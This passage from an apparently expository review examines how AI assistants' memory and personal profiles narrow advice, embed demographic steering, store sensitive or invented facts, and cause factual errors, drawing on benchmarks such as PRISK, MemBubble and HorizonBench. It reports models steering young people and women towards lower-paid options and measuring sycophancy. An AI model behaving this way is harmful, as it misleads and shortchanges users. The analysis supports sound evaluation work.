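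However, for two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, simple retrieval produced the most repetitive answers. In MemBubble, the elaborate MemoryOS narrowed answers as little as simple retrieval did. So sophisticated memory systems over-personalise more in most of the combinations, but not all. A better guess might be that a system over-personalises more when it reduces a conversation to a short fact, as mem0 does, because the fact no longer shows why the user mentioned it. Simple retrieval and MemoryOS both return passages of the original conversation. But A-Mem's notes also keep the original text, and A-Mem narrowed answers almost as much as mem0.

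The size of the falls in OP-Bench scores is weak evidence of how often over-personalisation happens, because reviewers kept a candidate question only if the answer written with memory was inappropriate compared with one written without it. This selection accounts for part of the fall. Comparisons between memory systems are less affected by it.

### Lists of advice

When an answer lists many options, a profile can narrow it by removing some of them. Wang and colleagues measured this in PRISK using useful-item recall, the share of the useful options that an answer includes.

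The study put 100 advice questions to 13 models on behalf of each of fifty users. Each user had a profile with ten fields: age, gender, marital status, profession, finances, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. Some profiles came from Reddit posts and others were invented. Each user also had past conversations, written for the study, that touched on the subject of the question but contained nothing that would help answer it. The model received the question alone, with the profile, with up to three retrieved conversations, or with both.

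| Model | Question only | With profile | With retrieved conversations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9% | 36.4% | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6% | 52.9% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

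Recall fell in all thirteen models, and in each one the profile lowered it more than the retrieved conversations did. With both, average recall fell from 81.3 to 39.6 per cent, or by about half. Wang and colleagues describe this loss as 41.7 per cent, but it is 41.7 percentage points. Retrieval had little chance of helping in this test because the stored conversations contained nothing useful. A real conversation might have mentioned that the user once trained as a bookkeeper, which would help with a question about extra income.

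These falls would be alarming if they held for real assistants, but another analysis in the same paper gives a much smaller figure. Wang and colleagues used a statistical method called regression to estimate the separate effects of the profile and the retrieved conversations, covering 200 pairs of users and questions under all four conditions. The estimated effect on recall was 5.5 points for the profile and 2.5 for the retrieved conversations. In the table, the effect of the profile is 37.8 points. The regression and the table agree to within about four points on PRISK's other two measures, which concern irrelevant personal references and sycophancy, so the discrepancy probably comes from how recall was calculated.

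Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their appendices contain two clues. One comes from the question for which the judge found all thirteen options useful to all five users. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average recall on it was 54 per cent without a profile and 35 per cent with one, a gap of about 19 points. In the main results, the same model's recall without a profile is 77.8 per cent. This is only one question, but the higher figure would make sense if several generic answers were pooled before the options were counted. If a single answer has a 50 per cent chance of including each useful option, three independent answers would together include 87.5 per cent of them on average. Comparing pooled generic answers with a single personalised answer would greatly exaggerate the loss.

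The other clue comes from a check in which Wang and colleagues varied how many conversations the system retrieved. With a profile and three retrieved conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a recall of 62.5 per cent in the check but 30.6 per cent in the main results, although the condition should be the same. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are 60.4 and 46.9 per cent. Whatever differed between the two runs changed recall by more than many of the effects in the table.

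The evidence that profiles reduce recall is still fairly strong. Recall fell for all 13 models, and the regression also shows a reduction. On two questions that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 33 of 40 users got fewer options with a profile than without one, and a teenage musician got only 13 per cent as many. But the average loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 38 points, and the table does not show that a profile hides half of what would help a user.

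Part of the loss comes from shorter lists. In the appendix example, four of the five users got fewer options with a profile. A model that explains how each suggestion suits a tired student has less room for other suggestions. PRISK did not hold the number of options constant, so it does not separate the effect of shorter lists from that of less varied options.

### Which options disappear, and for whom

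A shorter list matters more if it leaves out the same options for the same kinds of people. Wang and colleagues tested this with one question, about common ways to earn extra income. They compared how often users with and without a given attribute received each of 42 options.

Models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys, small paid tasks and work as a virtual assistant, and tended to leave out professional work and options with more room to grow. They pointed women towards selling crafts and freelance photography, and mentioned better-paid careers to them less often. They were less likely to offer consulting to users in poor physical health, even though it is one of the few well-paid options that a person can do sitting down at home. The instructions for the LLM judge that decided which options were useful give consulting as an example of work that remains reasonable for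 someone who is physically ill.

Older recommender systems could produce the same pattern by learning from what young people or women had clicked on. A language model can produce it from a single line in a profile, because its training text already contains the association. The user may never see that line, and the model's answer does not show that it left out consulting.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single question. With 42 options and a 5 per cent significance threshold, up to about two options per attribute would look significant by chance. Age and occupation are also correlated in the profiles, so an apparent link with one may be due to the other. Some of the steering may also be good advice. An eighteen-year-old with no work experience would gain little from a suggestion to become a consultant, and the comparison of how often each group received an option does not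 account for whether the option suited them.

### Getting a model to leave a preference out

Many of these losses would disappear if models could tell when a preference doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues tested this ability in RPEval, where each case pairs a question with a stored preference and the model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 12 per cent for GPT-5, even though the models were instructed to consider whether the preference was relevant. The human score is probably too high, since RPEval includes only cases where two people accepted the official label, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

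The models did even worse when they had to write an answer. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 ignored the irrelevant preference in only 2 to 7 per cent of their answers, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 46 per cent. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, and suggest that they attend more closely to everything in the context. That fits the written answers, but the smallest model scored lowest in the classification task. MemBubble tested several models newer than these four, which date from 2024 and 2025, and found that they still favoured preferences from other situations.

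Simple instructions do little to fix this. Feng and colleagues reminded the model that some preferences might be inappropriate and could be ignored, but its written answers hardly changed. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the rate at which it correctly ignored preferences to between 0 and 2 per cent, presumably because the prompt told it to combine the user's preferences with the situation.

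Tan and colleagues tried several things that a user or developer could do about lost variety:

- An instruction to give each user a novel answer had little effect. Each attempt was a separate conversation, so the model could not see which answers it had already given.
- Rewording the question in ten ways and asking each version once increased the variety in every condition, but all five memory mechanisms stayed below the results without memory.
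- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, helped up to a point. Beyond the usual value of 1.0, it added little.
- Giving the model more time to reason tended to reduce variety slightly.

They did not test the obvious alternative of asking for ten suggestions in one message, which would let the model avoid repeating itself.

Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the profile and the retrieved conversations were necessary. This nearly eliminated gratuitous personal references in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 15.6 to 91.0 on that measure, where 100 means none. Recall rose much less, from 30.6 to 38.9 per cent for Haiku and from 39.1 to 45.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, which reached 86.5 per cent when given no personal information. The largest gain in recall was 14.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

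The difference makes sense because a user's job is unnecessary for explaining what a balance sheet is, so a model that reasons before answering will leave it out. The job is relevant to a question about extra income, and the model is right to use it. Answers narrow when the model relies on the job too heavily, and checking whether a fact is necessary does not address how much weight to give it.

Feng and colleagues made more progress with a method called RP-Reasoner, which uses the wording of a question to decide how to treat a user's preference. For each possible treatment, the model generates the question a person who wanted that treatment would have asked, then ranks the treatments by how close that question is to the real one. It also ranks them by how plausible each would be for someone with that preference, and picks the treatment with the lowest sum of the two ranks. If a parent who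 eats plenty of protein asks for dishes for a child who likes vegetables, the method favours ignoring the protein preference, because the parent would probably have mentioned protein if they wanted it.

RP-Reasoner raised the rate at which written answers correctly ignored an irrelevant preference to between 70 and 78 per cent, with little loss when the preference did matter. It also fixed about 80 per cent of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant. It could struggle when people leave out a detail because they expect the assistant to remember it. Suppose a vegan asks for "good restaurants near me". Based on the wording, the model might rank ignoring the diet first, taking it into account second and obeying it third. Based on plausibility, it would rank them in the opposite order. Each option's two ranks would then add up to 4, and because the method breaks ties at random, it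 might ignore the diet.

RP-Reasoner also works much less well with several preferences at once. When Feng and colleagues combined up to three relevant preferences with several irrelevant ones, as any real profile would, it treated every preference correctly in only 1 to 4 per cent of the written answers.

Hu and colleagues found another drawback when they added a step that filters or condenses retrieved memories before the model answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20.0 per cent, lowered the model's score on a test of remembering facts about the user by as much as 8.5 per cent. The methods that left memory intact improved OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7 per cent. Developers who use these methods have to choose between an assistant that sometimes forgets important facts about the user and one that brings up irrelevant ones.

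### Whether users lose anything

In all these results, a missing option counts as a loss, but a user who gets good recommendations may not care about the missing ones. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate how useful PRISK's answers were, from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for the advice questions, averaged over the 13 models.

| Condition | Useful-item recall | Average usefulness | Answers rated 5 |
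|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.3% | 4.6 | 64% |
| With profile | 43.5% | 4.5 | 58% |
| With retrieved conversations | 55.0% | 4.4 | 52% |
| With both | 39.6% | 4.3 | 46% |

By PRISK's measure, recall halved, but the average rating fell by only 0.3. The simplest explanation is that users didn't need most of the missing options. Someone looking for extra income will take up only one or two ideas, so a list with five suitable ones is nearly as good as a list with ten.

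The other explanation is that people rated only the answer they saw. A reader has no reason to mark down a sensible list for leaving out consulting if nothing in it suggests that consulting was an option. Ratings also rose in cases designed so that personal information was irrelevant. For factual questions, the average was 3.1 without personal information and 3.4 with a profile, although the profiles had led the models to add unrelated remarks. Raters reward a personal touch, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer is complete. The raters were also judging on behalf of other people, most of whom they knew only from ten-line descriptions.

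Memory did less well in a study with real users. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people produced a profile from their own ChatGPT accounts and added notes about recent events in their lives. A model then answered questions they had asked ChatGPT, once with their memories and once without, and they compared the two answers. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9 per cent. The rest were ties.

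People liked personalisation less the more the instructions encouraged it. Under cautious instructions, which allowed memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, people chose the answer with memory 43.3 per cent of the time and the one without it 40.6 per cent. Under instructions to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. Preferences also varied by model. With ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent.

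Unlike users of a real assistant, participants saw both answers side by side, so they could notice when one contained something the other lacked. But they gave an overall preference and did not judge the range of options, so some may have disliked the tone or an unwanted reference to their private life. The comparisons also covered only the 15 of each person's 100 questions for which memory changed the answer most. The answers to the other 85 presumably differed less, so the typical benefit or harm would be smaller.

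Ten of the judges compared the same pairs again three days later and picked the same side only 68 per cent of the time. A difference of three points between answers with and without memory is therefore best read as no clear preference.

The same study tested a language model as a judge of which answer each person would choose. It was right in 59.6 per cent of the cases where the person had a strong preference, barely better than always guessing the more common choice. It also chose the answer with memory substantially more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate how much people like personalisation. A model trained on the participants' own choices was right in 72.8 per cent of cases, close to the 74 per cent of strong preferences that people repeated when asked again.

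PRISK is more exposed to this bias than MemBubble, because its recall figures depend on a model's judgement of which options would be useful to each user. MemBubble's judge only groups answers that mean the same thing, and its groupings came close to matching people's.

It is also unclear how well results from invented users apply to real ones. PRISK's profile condition gives the model ten facts about a person, including their mood and mental health, with every question. An assistant that selects from its memory might use one or two, or none. MemBubble takes its preferences from real people but surrounds each one with conversations that mostly belong to strangers. A real user's history would be more coherent. For example, someone who once praised Pat Metheny may have since asked about a dozen other musicians, and a memory system that stored those conversations might have more than one name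 to offer.

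## How errors enter a profile and build up

MemBubble's answers became less varied even though real people had expressed every stored preference. An assistant can also store something false about a user. It then leaves out options the user would have liked and includes others that meet a need the user doesn't have. Mistakes can enter when the assistant first writes a memory, when it rewrites it later, or when the user's life changes and the assistant doesn't update the memory.

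### Six kinds of error

These invented examples show how each kind of error could distort a later search.

| Error | What the user said or did | What the assistant stored | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Never mentioned an allergy | "Allergic to nuts" | Adds "nut-free" to a restaurant search and loses most Thai places |
| Passing remark made permanent | "I'm broke until payday" | "Has a tight budget" | Adds "cheap" to a search for a laptop two years later |
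| Plan recorded as done | "I'd love to move to Portland one day" | "Lives in Portland" | Finds restaurants in Portland for someone in San Francisco |
| Another person's need assigned to the user | Asked for gluten-free recipes for a visiting sister | "Eats gluten-free" | Leaves out ordinary bakeries |
| Qualification dropped | "I don't drink coffee in the evening" | "Doesn't drink coffee" | Leaves out coffee shops in a search for breakfast |
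| True fact gone stale | Was vegan, then began eating fish | "Vegan" | Leaves out seafood restaurants |

A stale fact was true when the assistant stored it, so comparing the memory with the original conversation won't show that it is out of date. That comparison can catch the other errors if the system has kept the conversation.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a memory with two errors. In a set of test conversations, a woman called Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The memory system recorded that she was actively building the academy and that her network was supporting the project. It had turned a hope into an activity and connected two separate facts. An assistant relying on this memory might search for coaches and insurance when she still needed advice on whether to start.

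Storing a passing remark can change later answers in ways the user doesn't see. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often models left important information out of answers when their memory contained a line about the user. Background facts, such as having left school at 15, made little difference, but remembered preferences and states led models to withhold such information. If a user once mentioned being anxious and bad with numbers, an assistant that stored the remark might later add "simple" to a mortgage search and miss the pages that compare total costs.

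People often shop, cook or play music for others, so an assistant can easily mistake someone else's need for the user's. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025), three language models described people's tastes from their listening histories. One history included a track called "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)", and one model cited it as a sign of interest in "calming and atmospheric soundscapes". The listener may enjoy the track, or may have played it to calm a dog.

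### How accurate ChatGPT's memories are

The best evidence from a real product comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories that CJR described. Eighty regular users obtained their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had stored memories for 65 of them.

The figure of 96 per cent created unasked comes from searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", which found an instruction in only 84 cases. The search would miss requests worded differently, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

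The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the memories. It found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28 per cent of them, and specially protected data, most often about health, in 7 per cent. These shares are approximate, because two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model only 74 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

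GPT-4o also found psychological insights in 52 per cent of the memories, and here the researchers agreed with it 93 per cent of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these memories were about what people wanted, preferred or hoped for. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Wishes and goals help with recommendations, but they are more open to interpretation than a name or a home town.

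Dash and colleagues state that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which is a poor measure of accuracy. If someone writes "My sister is vegan" and the assistant wrongly stores "User is vegan", two of the memory's three words match. If someone writes "I don't eat meat, eggs or dairy" and the assistant correctly stores "User is vegan", none of them match. The remaining 16 per cent is therefore not the share of memories that were false.

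A second test comes closer to answering that question. GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history, with these results:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The 65 users had about 32 memories each on average, so a typical user would have about three that were weakly supported or worse, and four or five that were inferences. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this memory weakly supported, although most people would probably make the same guess. A memory about a change of occupation seems to have come from a request to rewrite a fictional character. If ChatGPT mistook the character for a real person, it could search for the wrong career advice.

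The 4 per cent probably includes some correct memories, because GPT-4o did not have access to users' uploaded files. A name that ChatGPT had taken from a CV would look like an invention. GPT-4o may also have missed some errors, because the history it used as evidence included ChatGPT's earlier memories. If ChatGPT had wrongly stored that someone was vegan, a later memory about their vegan cooking could count as well supported.

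ChatGPT wrote all these memories as entries during conversations, under the older of its two memory designs. In the newer design, a background process keeps rewriting a summary, which gives mistakes more chances to enter. The study did not measure that process.

Liu and Zhao found more errors with a stricter test. They took 400 memories that two other systems had written from test conversations, divided each into its separate claims, connections and qualifications, and counted it as supported only if the earlier conversations supported every part. By that standard, 17 per cent of memories in one collection and 21 per cent in the other were unsupported. Some of these may have had support that their search for evidence missed, since it added at most 12 passages to those the memory system had cited. The systems and conversations also differ from those in the ChatGPT study, but a test that checks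 tense and connections should find more errors than one that gives the whole memory a single rating.

### How errors build up

Suppose that each time an assistant rewrites a profile, it keeps any given detail with probability 0.95. After twenty rewrites, the chance that the detail is still there is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If each rewrite kept any given detail with a probability of 0.95, an assistant that rewrote its profile every week would lose almost two-thirds of the original details in five months. If the probability were 0.99, it would keep 82 per cent of them, so a small improvement in each rewrite makes a large difference over time.

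This calculation assumes that every detail is equally likely to survive and that rewrites are independent. In practice, a vegan who keeps asking for recipes will keep reminding the assistant of their diet, while a detail that came up only once is lost for good if a rewrite drops it. Suppose half the details survive each rewrite with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but after twenty rewrites 82 per cent of the first half remain and only 15 per cent of the second, or 48 per cent overall. The profile keeps more details than the simple calculation suggests, but they are increasingly about the user's most frequent topics.

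Each rewrite also depends on earlier ones, because the assistant works from its existing memories. For example, it might wrongly store "User is vegan" after a conversation about the user's vegan sister. When the user next mentions cooking, the assistant looks up related notes before updating the profile, retrieves the false one, and adds "Cooks vegan meals at home". The next search for notes about food returns both. If the assistant retrieves only a few notes, these two may displace the one that mentions the sister, which was the only evidence that could have corrected them. Recommendations can also feed the mistake back into the profile if the user responds to suggestions based on it.

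Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, study this problem with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much accuracy is lost when information has to fit into a limited space. For a memory that holds *B* bits, they give a minimum error rate:

error rate ≥ (*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *N*

Here *N* is the number of possible answers to a question and *H* is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before consulting the memory. If there are 1,024 equally likely answers, *H* is 10. A system whose memory holds 4 bits will answer wrongly at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50 per cent of the time, whatever it chooses to keep. A profile has a further disadvantage because the assistant writes it before knowing the question, and must divide the space among everything the user might ask.

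They predict that errors from repeated summaries will more than double when the number of rewrites doubles, because each summary loses something and stored mistakes influence what the system retrieves for the next one. If each summary instead lost 5 per cent of the remaining details, independently of earlier errors, 40 per cent would be gone after ten rewrites and 64 per cent after twenty, so the second ten would do less damage than the first.

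In their own small test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, read a long document containing twelve facts and periodically replaced its notes with a summary. It then recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of the facts, and did worst when it had summarised most often. When the system kept the original text and looked up the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95 per cent. This is good evidence for keeping the original text, but weaker evidence for the predicted curve, because about half the facts were missing however often the model summarised.

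Liu and Zhao tracked how timing and certainty changed as two models repeatedly rewrote the same memories. Timing drifts when a rewrite changes the time of an event, and certainty drifts when a rewrite turns a possibility or plan into a fact, or the reverse.

| Model | Error | When first stored | By the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Certainty | 15.8% | 78.1% |
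| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Certainty | 12.0% | 92.6% |

If every pass had carried the same independent 8.4 per cent risk of a timing error, about 36 per cent of Gemma's memories would have had one after five passes, roughly half the observed figure. This fits the idea that errors accelerate. But Liu and Zhao caution that the trend is descriptive, because the set of memories and the model settings also changed between rounds. Some of the increase may not come from rewriting.

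### Evidence from agents that learn from their own work

The most detailed experiments on rewriting concern AI agents that write lessons for themselves after completing tasks. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then worked through the same puzzles again with the correct solutions available, updating its lessons after each one. With those lessons in its context, its accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

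Memory usually helped at first and then did harm. In a test of online shopping tasks, one method succeeded 64 per cent of the time with lessons from eight examples but 20 per cent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Stronger models that managed their own memory also declined after a peak. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, reached 80 at best with it, and fell to 68 after 400 steps.

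To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons on another stream of puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit existing lessons (the usual method) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
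| Keep the full record of each attempt and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, which supports the claim that old mistakes shape new summaries. Even the best summarising method did 6.6 points worse than the full record, because the first summary had left something out.

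These experiments apply only partly to facts about people. Repeatedly editing a text while relying on its earlier versions should carry similar risks. Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, so advice for one household task misled the agent on another. "Doesn't drink coffee" loses its condition in the same way. But a lesson generalises from several attempts, which makes it hard to write, while "vegan" or "lives in San Francisco" can be copied word for word. I expect simple facts to survive rewriting better than lessons do, and statements such as "prefers adventurous holidays", which generalise from several trips, to behave more like lessons.

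The full record is also less reliable as a source about users than about puzzles, because a correct solution stays correct, while a conversation from last year may describe a diet or job that the user has since given up.

### When the user's life changes

A user who changes jobs may want different things from an assistant without saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The assistant learns about the new job but not the new preference.

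One test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Each question offers five replies, and the model has to pick the one that suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. All 25 models chose this outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent right, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

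These scores are worse than they would be on ordinary questions, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. That filter may also help explain why ten models did worse than random guessing, since models often make the same wrong first guess.

The models had more trouble inferring the new preference than finding the relevant conversation. Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Memory and retrieval systems didn't help either, because the conversation about the life event never mentions the new preference.

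An assistant that discarded old preferences after every life event would usually be making a mistake. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that a planned experience might affect, before and after it happened. Only 17.5 per cent of the experiences produced a large change, defined as a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences. Asking the user one question, whether the new job has changed what they want, would avoid both keeping outdated preferences and discarding ones that still hold.

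Even when a user clearly describes a change in preferences, the assistant's advice may not change. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on shared memory for AI agents (unrelated to Hagar's software of the same name), describes a user who first prefers familiar places and predictable outings, then starts exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. A cousin later suggests a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule. The system had stored and retrieved both descriptions, but nothing marked the old one as out of date, and the system still relied on it when giving advice about the tour.

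Other interests end. The failures in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test based on records of real users' activity, included answers built around car shipping and cruise planning long after those interests had ended. Someone who has shipped a car rarely needs to ship another, but a similarity search will keep returning that topic whenever a question mentions cars or transport.

### Whose tastes profiles describe badly

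Errors may also affect some users more than others. In the music study, Sguerra and colleagues asked 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer to rate descriptions of their taste from 1 to 7. Each person saw twelve profiles that three language models had written from that person's listening data over four periods, ranging from 30 days to a year, mixed with five profiles of other people. Participants generally rated their own profiles higher than other people's, so the descriptions did capture something real about their taste.

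People who listened to a narrow range of music gave their profiles higher ratings than people with broad tastes. Each profile summarised 15 tracks, which may be enough for a metal fan but not for someone who also likes reggae, jazz and Brazilian funk. One participant who listened to a lot of reggae found no mention of it in any description. Another complained that a profile listed a genre as a favourite because of one heavily played track. If an assistant used these profiles to choose music, listeners with the broadest tastes could miss out on the most music they like.

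With all three models, profiles with more rap received lower ratings and profiles with more metal received higher ones. This held after the researchers adjusted for each listener's usual genres, age and breadth of taste. The models may have learned less accurate descriptions of rap from their training text, or the rap tracks may have been labeled less well. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its sample of 64 people from one company is small and unusual.

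Participants also reported invented track names and songs credited to the wrong artist, and one noticed more of these errors in longer descriptions. How much people liked a profile was only weakly related to how well it predicted what else they listened to, and for one of the three models the relationship was unclear. So a user who approves of their profile may still get poor recommendations from it.

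### Keeping the original record

If the assistant keeps the original conversations, it can check a memory against them or rebuild a damaged profile. Keeping the originals worked better in both the document and puzzle experiments, and in MemBubble the full history narrowed answers far less than selected memories did. But a full record also includes beliefs and preferences the user has since dropped, and the models in HorizonBench chose outdated preferences even when given the whole history. It also includes health details and private worries that the user may prefer the company to delete.

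Checking memories automatically is difficult too. When Liu and Zhao asked models to decide whether a proposed memory was supported, the models accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. More detailed checks can lead models to reject valid memories. When the researchers asked Gemma to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent.

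### Dating and retiring entries

A date shows how old a memory is, and some memories can be given an end date when they are saved. "Going to Singapore in July" is no longer a plan in August, and OpenAI's background process makes this kind of update. *PersonaMem-v3* recommends storing more than a topic label, including how recent an interest is, whether it is growing or fading, any evidence against it, and the conditions under which it should stop applying.

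*TEPA* (2026) shows that outdated entries can make a profile worse than having none. In one test, users' preferences reversed and feedback in the current session revealed the new ones. A system that only added memories succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for a system with no memory. The old preference still matched the subject of the request, so the system kept retrieving it. Letting the newest entry replace the old one helped but still did worse than no memory. A method that tested new entries and withdrew outdated ones only matched the system with no memory, a poor result for a more complicated system. However, the test favoured having no memory, since the current session contained the information the system needed.

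Replacing old entries with new ones can also create errors. If a user who always rejects a certain wine buys a bottle for a friend, the purchase is the most recent evidence but is weak evidence of the user's taste. Dates on entries help only when the system also records whom a request was for.

### Letting users edit the profile

Users know more about themselves than any checker does, but letting them correct their profiles works only if they notice the mistakes and the system responds to the corrections. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested the second condition with film recommendations. They edited written profiles to ask for more or less of 94 topics, from genres such as mystery to sensitive subjects such as the death of a dog. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then scored 100 films for each user, half of them relevant to the topic.

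Most edits changed the rankings in the intended direction, but only slightly. Asking for more of a topic raised it in the rankings for 89 of the 94 topics, and asking for less lowered it for 76. On average, a relevant film moved up about 2.4 places out of 100 or down about 1.3. Edits about genres had more effect than edits about sensitive subjects. When someone asked not to see films in which the dog dies, those films moved down by about a twentieth of a place.

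Much of the weakness arose because the model didn't know what each film contained. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the film descriptions, a request for less of a topic moved films with that topic down about eight places. Rewriting the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because it removed statements that contradicted the request.

When the system ranked films by how similar their embeddings were to the profile's, the same request for less of a topic moved films on that topic up by about 2.4 places. This happened because a profile that mentions mystery films, even to reject them, has an embedding closer to theirs than a profile that never mentions them. A user who adds "I'm no longer vegan" to a profile could get more vegan restaurants from such a system, so deleting the word "vegan" would be safer.

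Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found that editing user profiles in one system made almost no useful difference to its recommendations. When they changed a profile from a fan of romantic comedies to a fan of crime films, the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films all rose by similar amounts. Crime films went from 28 to 30 per cent of the top 50. Even before the edits, the system personalised its recommendations very little. Given one film that a user had chosen and 99 others, it ranked the chosen film only slightly better than chance would. Mamie and van den Bergh blame its training, which rewarded it for predicting ratings and not for putting films in the right order. An older method with the same kind of training did about as badly, while one trained to rank did much better.

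Neither study tested an assistant that writes its own search queries. Deleting "vegan" from such an assistant's profile of a user keeps the word out of its queries, which should matter more than moving a film by a place or two. The deletion will last only if the assistant doesn't find "vegan" again in an old chat or email when it next rewrites the profile.

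## How a profile can make factual answers wrong

A profile can be correct in every detail and still lead an assistant to a wrong answer. Suppose the vegan user asks which foods are good sources of vitamin B12. Meat, fish, eggs, dairy products and fortified foods are, but an assistant that tries to suit the user's diet might suggest tempeh and seaweed, which are unreliable sources.

Factual error is a different fault from narrowing. An answer that names only fortified soya milk and fortified cereal is correct, though narrow. A list of twelve foods, from beef to tempeh, covers more but is partly wrong. Useful-item recall doesn't detect the mistake, because adding a false item doesn't change the score. Class entropy may rise if the false item belongs to a new class.

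### Right without the user's data, wrong with it

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) call a hallucination personalisation-induced when the model answers a question correctly without the user's data but incorrectly with it.

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, turn the same idea into a rate:

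breakage rate = questions right without the preference but wrong with it / questions right without the preference

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a profile. With the profile, it still gets 76 of those right, and it gets 3 of the other 20 right. The breakage rate is 4/80 = 5 per cent, but accuracy falls by only one percentage point, from 80 to 79 per cent. The breakage rate does not count answers that the profile corrected, so a tester should report both figures.

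Chance can also produce breakage. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, a correct first answer will be followed by a wrong one 10 per cent of the time even if nothing has changed. Sun and colleagues avoid most of this by having the model always choose the most likely next piece of text. Someone testing a commercial assistant usually can't do that, and needs to ask each question repeatedly to get a baseline, as with the Jaccard index.

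### A test built to confuse the model

Sun and colleagues built PFQABench, a test with 1,000 questions for 500 users whose long chat histories come from an existing memory test. Half the questions need the user's history. The other half are general-knowledge questions that require the model to combine several facts, and their answers should not depend on that history.

The study used factual questions chosen to be confusing. For each of a user's past conversations, it found the ten questions closest in meaning, then ranked all of that user's candidate questions by how often and how closely they matched. Each user got one question from their top 100. The user's history is therefore on a similar subject to the question but doesn't contain the answer.

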